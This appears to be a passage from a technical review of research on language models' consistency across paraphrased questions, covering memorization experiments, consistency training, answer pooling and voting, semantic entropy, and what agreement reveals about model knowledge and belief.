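When trained on one biography per person, the model memorized the text but usually could not use it to answer questions. Given the words leading up to a fact, it predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. But when asked a question, it got only 33% of birth dates right and averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

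Changing the order of the sentences helped more than rewording them. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that a fixed order lets the model predict each fact from the ones before it. If the employer always comes fifth, the model can learn that someone with this birth date, university and field of study works at Meta, without linking Meta to the person's name, which is all a question supplies. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from the name alone.

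Probes supported this explanation. With one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe was almost always right before any of the six facts had appeared. The model's accuracy on the questions closely followed the accuracy of a second probe, which received only the person's name.

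A model that can recall facts about a named person may not be able to name the person from those facts. In a later paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that models scored almost zero on inverse searches like this, even when they had stored the facts perfectly.

### Does every fact need several wordings?

A model can learn to use a fact it has seen in only one wording if the rest of its training text is varied enough. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of another 100,000 people to the training data, with five reworded and reordered versions for each person. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The model had apparently learned a general way of linking facts to names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the varied text probably has to resemble the biographies.

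Including questions in the first stage of training also helped. When the model was trained on only one biography per person, along with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. However, questions made up 80% of the training entries in that test, far more than in ordinary training data.

The results also held for more natural biographies written by a Llama model. Adding people with several biographies raised accuracy on people with only one from 10.0% to 76.3%. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from their later work with 20 million people and a one-billion-parameter model, and say another group confirmed the findings on a pretrained Llama 7B. But five biographies provide much less variety than the web does for a well-known person. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 short texts per invented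 entity in each language, including blog posts, advertisements and forum replies.

These experiments tested each fact with a single question wording, so they show whether a model can answer from a biography, but not whether its answers agree across paraphrases. They do suggest one cause of disagreement. A model that has linked a fact to Redpath's name should recall it after either "passed away in" or "life ended in", but a model that can reach the fact only through the surrounding text may recall it after just one of those phrases.

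### Editing a single fact

Researchers can also test how a finished model stores a fact by changing it. They adjust some of the model's parameters until "Anne Redpath passed away in" produces a new answer, such as "Glasgow". They then ask about her death in wordings that they did not use for the edit:

carry-over = number of unused wordings that now receive the new answer / number of unused wordings tested

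If an edit makes the model answer "Glasgow" to four of five wordings that weren't used to make it, carry-over is 80%. If all the wordings rely on one stored fact, successfully editing that fact should change the answer to all of them. An edit that changes the answer only to the prompt it was made with may have changed a link between one phrase and an answer.

High carry-over can be misleading, because the edit may have made "Glasgow" more likely in any sentence about Redpath. Researchers also need to check that the model's answers to other questions about her, and about where other painters died, haven't changed. Low carry-over is also ambiguous, because the edit may have missed the parameters that the other wordings depend on.

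*PASTA* (2026) updates a model with new information by training it on paraphrases instead of editing one prompt at a time. A language model rewrites each news article in several ways, and the model being updated continues its pretraining on the rewrites. This resembles giving each invented person several biographies.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Elazar and colleagues trained a model directly to give the same answer across wordings. For each pair of wordings, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers. Their consistency loss adds up the differences:

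L_c = Σ [ KL(Q_n ‖ Q_m) + KL(Q_m ‖ Q_n) ], over all pairs of wordings n and m

Q_n is the set of answer probabilities for wording n. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(Q ‖ R) = Σ Q(answer) × log [ Q(answer) / R(answer) ]

Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.6 and London 0.4 under one wording, and the reverse under another. The divergence in each direction is about 0.08, so the pair adds about 0.16 to the loss. If the model gives London 0.9 and Edinburgh 0.1 under both wordings, the pair adds nothing even though both answers are wrong, because the consistency loss measures only how much the answers differ.

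To preserve what the model already knew, Elazar and colleagues combined this loss with the model's ordinary loss for filling gaps:

L = λL_c + L_MLM

λ is the weight of the consistency loss. BERT-base was trained on three relations, including a work's original language, and tested on 25 others.

| Training | Accuracy in the original wording | Pairwise agreement | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
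| No further training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Gap-filling loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training with the consistency loss alone produced by far the highest agreement, but it lowered accuracy below the 24.4% scored by the program that always gives the most common answer. This is clear evidence that agreement can increase without better knowledge.

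Training with both losses raised accuracy as well as agreement, and the gains extended to facts, relations and sentence patterns that the model had not trained on. But the gap-filling loss alone produced almost half of the gain in agreement and more than half of the gain in all-wordings accuracy. The gains did not carry over to answering paraphrased questions about a supplied passage.

Testing on new relations matters because a model can learn which answers are common for the relations it trained on. In the UniArk study, Yang and colleagues tuned a model on factual prompts, then tested it on prompts with the subject removed, so nothing identified the fact in question. The model still gave the expected answer 13% to 16% of the time, depending on the tuning method, compared with 5% before tuning. Their training method discourages such guesses, and they report that it improved accuracy and consistency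 under new wordings.

### Training a model to check its answer

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models on multiple-choice questions. The training instructions were to restate the question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option was still the answer.

Choi tested each question in three wordings, with the options in eight orders. The consistency score is based on how much accuracy varied between wordings:

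score = −log₂(average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings)

The table converts the scores back to standard deviations, so lower numbers mean less variation.

| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Variation before | Variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
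| Qwen 3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

*Variation is in percentage points.*

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. A question gets a full consistency score even if the model answers every wording of it incorrectly.

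Llama's improvement may partly result from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark includes only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly under every option order in one or two of the three wordings. Because Choi picked questions on which Llama was unstable, almost any change to the model could make its answers to them look more stable. Mistral's and Qwen's gains on general knowledge are better evidence, though Qwen's is small.

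The gains on general knowledge extended to questions that were not in the training set. But the same two models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, and every question was multiple choice. The improvement may also come from the trained model checking its answer while writing it, which would not require a change in how it stores facts.

### Training across formats

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on several response formats makes a model's success depend less on the format. They split the questions into training and test sets before rewriting them, so no test question appeared in training in any form. The table shows the results for GLM4-9B.

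| Training questions | Multiple choice | True/false | Open question | Fill in the blank | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 26.6% | 24.8% | 12.1% |
| All in four formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 19.6% |
| A random 30% in four formats, the rest multiple choice | 51.6% | 73.9% | 30.7% | 28.0% | 17.0% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 26.6% | 22.6% | 12.1% |

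The last two rows use the same number of training examples, so the difference between them must come from the variety of formats. Training on multiple choice alone improved multiple-choice accuracy but did not change the share of questions solved in all four formats. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

Some of the gain in the last column comes from higher accuracy in each format. But when the model answered a fill-in-the-blank question correctly, it also became more likely to succeed in the other three formats. It did so 49% of the time without training, 53% after multiple-choice training, and about 60% after either kind of multi-format training. Success therefore became less dependent on format, but this explains only part of the rise from 12.1% to 19.6%.

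The test questions were new, so the model probably became better at using facts it had already stored, though it may also have learned to phrase answers in a way the graders would accept. All four formats tested were also used in training, so the study doesn't show that the gains extend to new formats. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of difficult tasks, accuracy after full multi-format training rose by at most 1.2 points in any format.

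### Training on rewordings that cause errors

*Hallucination-R1* trains one model to write paraphrases that make another model answer wrongly. A paraphrase gets no reward if a judge decides that it changes the question's meaning. Otherwise, it gets more reward for differing from other paraphrases and for producing a wrong answer. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on paraphrases like these of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

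They tested the model on up to eight paraphrases of each question, written by *Hallucination-R1* or by one of three ordinary models. The table shows results for two of these four sources.

| Questions and source of paraphrases | Average accuracy | All-wordings accuracy | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions, *Hallucination-R1* | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
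| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| PopQA, *Hallucination-R1* | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% → 17.9% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

*Accuracy before and after training.*

Average and all-wordings accuracy rose in every test, so the training did more than teach the model to repeat its errors. Accuracy rose even with paraphrases from the other two sources, so the model had not just adapted to the style of its training paraphrases. The gains were smaller on PopQA, which is the better test of new facts because the training questions came from a different set, SimpleQuestions. The study did not test whether the gains extended to other response formats.

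Any-wording accuracy fell in every test. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, which a more consistent model makes less often. Others may have been facts that the model could produce under at least one wording before training, but under none of the tested wordings afterward. The researchers conclude that the training mainly made existing knowledge more reliable instead of adding new facts. The rise in all-wordings accuracy supports this, but the fall in any-wording accuracy means the training may also have made some of that knowledge inaccessible.

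## Pooling answers over several wordings

Pooling tries to get a more reliable answer from a model without retraining it. For the question of where Anne Redpath died, the procedure has five steps:

1. Write several wordings of the question. A language model usually does this, often the same one that will answer.
2. Discard any wording that changes the meaning, such as "Where did Anne Redpath live?"
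3. Ask the model each remaining wording in a separate conversation, so that no answer can influence another.
4. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Edinburgh" and "She died in Edinburgh" count as the same answer.
5. Choose the answer that appears most often, or average each answer's probability over the wordings and choose the highest.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes three ways to group answers by meaning: testing for entailment in both directions, asking a second language model, and comparing sentence embeddings. A program that counts "10 cents" and "$0.10" as different answers splits the votes between them, much as surface form competition splits probability.

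Voting and averaging can also give different results. Suppose two wordings each give London a probability of 0.55 and Edinburgh 0.45, while a third gives Edinburgh 0.95 and London 0.05. London wins the vote by two to one, but Edinburgh has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.38. Averaging accounts for how strongly the model favors each answer, but it requires access to the probabilities.

A related method, called self-consistency, runs a single prompt many times at a temperature above zero and takes a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for reasoning problems, where several chains of steps can lead to the same answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) points out that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the most probable answer for that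 prompt. If the wording "Anne Redpath's life ended in" makes "London" the most probable answer, running it more often only makes "London" more likely to win the vote, while a different wording could change the result.

In self-paraphrasing, the model instead sees all the wordings in one prompt and gives a single answer, so there is no vote.

### When a vote helps

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each of five wordings gives the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote is right if at least three wordings are:

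P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 0.7, the majority is right 84% of the time. If *p* is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. The last column of the table shows a model whose average *p* is also 0.7, with 0.9 on 60% of questions and 0.4 on the other 40%.

| Wordings | *p* = 0.7 on every question | *p* = 0.4 on every question | Mixture of 0.9 and 0.4 |
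|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 72% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 66% |

For the mixture, five wordings add only two points, because the model was already right on most of the easy questions and voting lowers its accuracy on the hard ones. With 25 wordings, the losses outweigh the gains. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which voting accuracy rose and then fell as the number of model calls increased. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting over repeated samples hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Agreement among the first few samples did not show which problems would benefit from a vote.

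Voting can tolerate more errors on free-text questions, because wrong answers can differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote can succeed even if each sample is right only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. If *p* is 0.4 and no two wrong answers match, two right answers out of five are enough to win, so the vote succeeds at least 66% of the time. But factual errors often match. For example, a model that associates Redpath with London may give that city under several wordings.

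### Prompts that make the same mistakes

In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) measured how much the errors from different prompts overlap. They gave GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, five prompts for each of three language-understanding tasks. For each pair of prompts, they divided the number of questions the model got wrong with both by the number it got wrong with at least one. If two prompts each had 60% accuracy and their errors were independent, the overlap would be 0.16/0.64, or 25%. The measured overlap averaged 40% when the prompts used different templates and 42% when they used different solved examples.

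Voting had little effect with these prompts. Compared with the average prompt, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on one task and lowered it by 2 points on another. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the simple vote with a weighted one. Their method uses patterns of agreement between prompts to estimate how accurate each prompt is and which prompts tend to duplicate one another's answers, without needing the right answers. It beat a simple vote by up to 8.7 points. It did worse on four of 20 tasks, by at most one point.

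They also rewrote the tasks as open questions, which makes it possible to separate the effect of better prompts from that of pooling. The table shows two tasks in which GPT-J had to answer from memory and one, RTE, in which it had to judge whether a supplied text supports a claim.

| Task | Ordinary prompt with three examples | Average of the rewritten prompts | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (from memory) | 13.7% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
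| WebQuestions (from memory) | 29.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| RTE (supplied text) | 58.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% |

*The pooled answer is a simple vote for the first two tasks and a weighted vote for RTE.*

On questions the model had to answer from memory, all of the improvement came from better prompts and none from pooling. Arora and colleagues also found that their full method helped less on tasks that rely on memorised knowledge. This is probably partly because different prompts can direct a model to different parts of a supplied text but can't add a fact it never learned. GPT-J is old and small, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

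### Majority answers on factual questions

In a newer test, Faghih and colleagues report majority-answer results for 13 models on four sets of questions. The majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original wording in eight of the 52 combinations, equally accurate in five and less accurate in 39. On SimpleQA, only GPT-4.1 improved, by 0.1 points. Their table lists right answers lost and gained separately, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends.

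| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, majority | Right answers lost | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 6.8% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 15.1% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 16.3% | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 38.4% | 4.3 | 4.4 |

*Results on SimpleQA. The last two columns are percentage points of all questions, calculated from the flip rates.*

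GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of the questions correctly under at least one wording, but the majority answer was correct for only 38.4%. Voting can't recover a right answer that appears under only a few wordings if the other wordings produce the same wrong answer.

GPT-4o's majority accuracy, like its average accuracy across wordings, fell partly because the model abstained more often. When it answered, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 45% for the original wording.

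These figures come from a vote over grades, so they don't show how well a vote over answers would work. If GPT-4o answers "Edinburgh" under two wordings and "I don't know" under three, the majority grade is "not attempted", but a system that ignored abstentions would answer "Edinburgh". It would probably give more right answers and more wrong ones.

Faulty paraphrases may also have contributed to the poor results. In a separate analysis of grade-school mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues tested 15 models with their usual filter and with two stricter ones. Majority voting beat the original wording for two models with the usual filter, and for eight or nine with the stricter ones. Most of the changes were small, and the figures for the usual filter differ somewhat from those in the main results, so the exact counts are uncertain. Still, checking the wordings seems to affect whether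 voting helps.

### Putting the wordings in one prompt

Faghih and colleagues also tested self-paraphrasing on part of SimpleQA. They prompted the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand it better, and then give one answer or say that it didn't know. Writing the paraphrases in a separate step made no meaningful difference in early tests.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
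|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% → 5% |

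*Results with the original prompt and with self-paraphrasing. The last column is calculated from the other two.*

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that self-paraphrasing can partially recover latent knowledge. But those six also gave more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 attempted about 32 more questions per hundred and got only three more right. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-3.5's score falls from −30 to −56 per hundred questions. GPT-4o's score rises from about −5 to −0.5, even though it gave fewer correct answers.

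"Recovering knowledge" could mean that the paraphrases helped a model retrieve a fact it had missed, or only that the model guessed where it had previously declined to answer. Most of GPT-3.5's change looks like guessing. A simple instruction to answer more often might have had the same effect, and comparing the two prompts at the same number of attempted answers would test this. GPT-4.1 provides better evidence of retrieval, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong ones by only 0.2. Even then, the improvement may have come from writing any text at all before answering. A control in which the model wrote about the question at similar length, without paraphrasing it, could rule this out.

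Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, found that redundant information in the prompt made several models, including Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, answer more consistently across wordings. They then used a search engine to find existing questions similar to the user's and added these to the prompt, which improved results on factual questions by 4 to 8 percentage points.

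Retrieved questions, unlike paraphrases, can contain new facts. For example, "Which Scottish painter died in Edinburgh in 1965?" resembles a question about Redpath's death and includes the answer. An improvement from using retrieved questions therefore isn't by itself evidence that the model already knew the answer.

Some prompting methods are designed to make answers more consistent. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that its method, Ask-to-Choose, raised accuracy measures by up to 47% on reworded TruthfulQA questions. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, used a sequence of prompts to get models to answer questions from memory with high consistency. As with training for consistency, more agreement is an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall.

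### Disagreement as a warning

Answers to several wordings can also provide a confidence estimate. If two of three wordings give "Athens" and the third gives "Paris", confidence in "Athens" is about 67%. A user can calculate this without access to the model's probabilities.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested the idea with Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on multiple-choice science questions. Each model rewrote each question in ten ways, leaving the options unchanged, and answered every version. They compared four kinds of rewriting, from replacing words with synonyms to "expansion", which makes the question longer and more detailed. The table compares expansion against a single answer and against repeated sampling of the original question.

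| Model | Method | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Single answer | 74.2% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| | Repeated sampling | 74.6% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| | Expanded wordings | 60.2% | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | Single answer | 48.3% | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| | Repeated sampling | 43.6% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| | Expanded wordings | 37.3% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 13B | Single answer | 50.8% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
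| | Repeated sampling | 46.2% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| | Expanded wordings | 44.1% | 0.78 | 0.72 |

*Results on ARC-Challenge. A single answer counts as 100% confident.*

The AUC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the confidence in each option and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Wrong answers and misplaced confidence both raise the score, so lower is better.

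For Mistral, disagreement between wordings predicted errors much better than disagreement between repeated samples, but accuracy fell by 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewrites may have destroyed the question's meaning. In one of their examples, the question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food. The expanded version adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion", which could push a model toward the two options that mention enzymes and away from "saliva in the mouth".

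A user could avoid part of this loss by keeping the answer to the original question and treating disagreement among the rewordings only as a warning. The study instead always uses the vote winner as its answer.

A model's confidence can also change with the wording. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a small model on a language model's activations and pooling the small model's predictions over paraphrases. The method builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This guarantee requires that the questions used to set up the method be comparable to those it is later used on. If only the later questions have been reworded, the guarantee needs a further assumption about how the paraphrases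 were produced. The method also needs access to activations, so users of most commercial models couldn't apply it themselves.

### Cost compared with repeated sampling

New wordings take more work than repeated samples because they have to be written and checked. In Faghih and colleagues' procedure, eight usable paraphrases take at least eight calls to write and eight to check. Answering them and the original question takes nine more, for a total of at least 25. Those 25 calls could instead produce 25 repeated samples of the original question, not counting the work of grouping the answers. Self-paraphrasing needs only one call, though with a longer reply.

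*Just rephrase it!* comes closest to an equal comparison, with ten answers per question as its default. Across nine combinations of three models and three test sets, the best version of rewording with greedy decoding had a higher AUC than the best version of repeated sampling in eight, but a worse Brier score in six. Rewording also needed extra calls to write the new versions, so equalizing the total number of calls would further favor repeated sampling. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that well-tuned rewording with greedy decoding generally matches or beats the other methods on every measure.

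Repeated sampling may also help only a little with factual questions. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), adding samples raised an ordinary vote's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 70.9% to 73.1%. When a model gives short answers without reasoning, a vote over many samples often returns the same answer as greedy decoding, which takes one call.

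Faghih and colleagues describe rewording and repeated sampling as complementary, and a tester could combine them by drawing a few samples from each wording. Whether the added variety is worth the extra work depends on why the model fails. If the original wording is the problem, a few good paraphrases may produce the right answer when no number of repeated samples would. If the model never learned the fact, neither method can supply it, and disagreement among the answers is useful mainly as a reason to look the fact up.

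## What agreement and disagreement say about knowledge and belief

Agreement across wordings is evidence that a model knows a fact if agreement is more common for facts it knows than for facts it doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts in a test, and its answers agree across the paraphrase set for 90% of the facts it knows and 40% of the facts it doesn't. Then

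P(known | answers agree) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70 = 0.77

Agreement raises the probability that the model knows the fact from 60% to 77%, and disagreement lowers it to 20% (0.06/0.30). How strongly agreement counts as evidence depends on the ratio between the rate of agreement when the model knows the fact and the rate when it doesn't, here 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the two rates were equal, agreement would leave the probability at 60%.

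Suppose the tester writes a second set of wordings and finds agreement again. If the two results were independent, the probability would rise to 88%. But a model that gives a default answer to the first set will probably give it to the second too, so more agreement of the same kind may add little evidence.

### How strong the evidence is

Elazar and colleagues split the ParaRel facts into those that a model got right under at least one wording and those it never got right. BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings of a fact 65.2% of the time in the first group and 48.1% of the time in the second. The first group contained 65.7% of the facts, so if two randomly chosen wordings agree, the probability that the fact is in that group rises only from 65.7% to about 72%.

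The split between known and unknown facts also depends on the same answers whose agreement it is meant to explain. A model that gives many different answers to a question is more likely to get one right by luck, which puts some unstable guesses in the "known" group and lowers the agreement there. A better test would use separate evidence, such as answers to another set of wordings, to determine which facts a model knows.

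Two other studies allow a similar comparison, though they group facts by whether the model's answer was correct. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* reports agreement for small models on two sets of facts, zsRE and Wikidata5m. Zhang and colleagues altered finance questions in ten ways and counted how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave highly consistent answers.

| Test | Agreement, known or correct | Agreement, other facts | Ratio for agreement | Ratio for disagreement |
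|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, BERT-large | 65.2% | 48.1% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| zsRE | 91.8% | 61.4% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Wikidata5m | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Finance questions | 92.5% | 60.2% | 1.5 | 5.3 |

*The ratios are calculated from the published figures. The last column shows how many times more common disagreement is among the other facts. The finance row counts answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8.*

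Agreement is weak evidence of a correct answer in all four rows. Disagreement is much stronger evidence of an error on zsRE and the finance questions, because the models rarely changed a correct answer there. The measures differ between rows, and some of the finance alterations went beyond rewording, including one that reversed the question's meaning.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, calculate it in three steps:

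1. The model answers the question ten times at temperature 1.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning, testing for entailment in both directions.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are added up, and the entropy is

SE = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c, scaled so that the probabilities of all groups add up to 1. If probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them.

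| Ten answers about Anne Redpath's place of death | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 "Edinburgh" | 0 |
| 10 "London" | 0 |
| 5 "Edinburgh", 5 "London" | 0.69 |
| 5 "Edinburgh", 3 "London", 2 "Glasgow" | 1.03 |

Semantic entropy is designed to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

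The method misses stable errors because ten identical wrong answers have the same entropy as ten identical right ones, as the second row of the table shows. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give common misconceptions in the training data as one cause. The method can also raise a false alarm if the grouping is too fine, as when it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

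Semantic entropy also can't detect that an answer depends on the wording, because it samples answers to only one wording. A model that always writes "Edinburgh" after "passed away in" and "London" after "life ended in" has an entropy of zero for both. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) addresses this by sampling answers to paraphrases as well. Another limit is that instruction-tuned models may give very similar answers even when they are uncertain (*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, 2026).

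### Stable errors in newer tests

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the number of other errors fell sharply. If this pattern continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of larger models' mistakes, and agreement between answers will be weaker evidence that they are correct.

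Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees the lower range. An error counts as self-consistent only if the sampled answers agree, so its entropy should be close to zero, while some right answers vary and have a higher entropy. Probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because the definition does not refer to the model's activations.

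Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. That answer was right on 52% of these questions, compared with 48% of all questions, so high agreement was almost useless as a sign of correctness. Agreement was more useful when GPT-4.1-mini reasoned in steps, where accuracy was 72% on high-agreement questions and 58% overall. The students wrote their own prompts, but in a smaller test with a fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than the mini version and no more accurate.

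In the finance study, 78% of the highly consistent errors were identical across the original question and all three of its variants, and 69% for paraphrases alone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also shared 159 of these errors, 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues expected if the models failed independently. Some overlap would occur because certain questions are hard for every model, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a stable error in both. Tan and colleagues found less overlap between two older models, with Llama 3.1 70B consistently making the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Comparing models can therefore catch some stable errors, but agreement between models is not independent confirmation.

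### Where false agreement comes from

A model can repeat a wrong answer because it learned a common misconception. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) paraphrased the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite such misconceptions. For OPT-2.7B, an early open model, the correlation between accuracy and people's ratings of consistency was −0.10. Rewording can't expose a misconception that the model repeats every time, so a tester needs to check the answers against an outside source.

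Default answers, like those of the trivial program in ParaRel, also produce agreement. A tester can look for defaults by asking the same question about other subjects. If a model answers "Edinburgh" for every Scottish painter, including invented ones, then giving the same answer each time for Redpath is not evidence that it knows where she died.

Answers can also agree because all the wordings share a cue. Suppose every question about where Anne Redpath died calls her "the Scottish painter", and the model guesses Edinburgh from "Scottish". The answers agree because rewording the rest of the question doesn't remove the cue. Removing "Scottish", or asking about a Scottish painter who died elsewhere, would be a better test than ten more paraphrases. In multiple-choice questions, the options can also supply such a cue.

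### From knowledge to belief

Giving the same wrong answer across wordings counts against knowledge, but it is what we would expect from a false belief. Someone who believes that Redpath died in London will say so however the question is worded. But default answers and cues shared across the wordings can also produce agreement without any belief about Redpath, so agreement is not clearly better evidence of belief than of knowledge.

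Three accounts give stability across wordings different roles:

| Account | What counts as evidence of belief | Role of stability |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* | Patterns in the model's answers | One of several properties, with no fixed threshold |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | An internal representation of truth | Rephrasing should not change the belief read from the model |
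| Smolin and Wilder | Successful prediction of the model's behaviour | Answers may differ if one degree of belief predicts them all |

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing beliefs is a useful way to predict behaviour. It also draws on a definition of belief as an informational state, separate from motivation, in a system that responds to new information and is somewhat logically consistent. The paper tests whether a model's answers agree across paraphrases and whether they are logically consistent. For example, a model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "A viper has a brain". The tested model judged such consequences correctly 85.6% of the time, but when it rejected a consequence, it rejected the original claim only 16.5% of the time. The authors conclude that the models, which had about 100 million parameters,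 had belief-like qualities to a limited extent.

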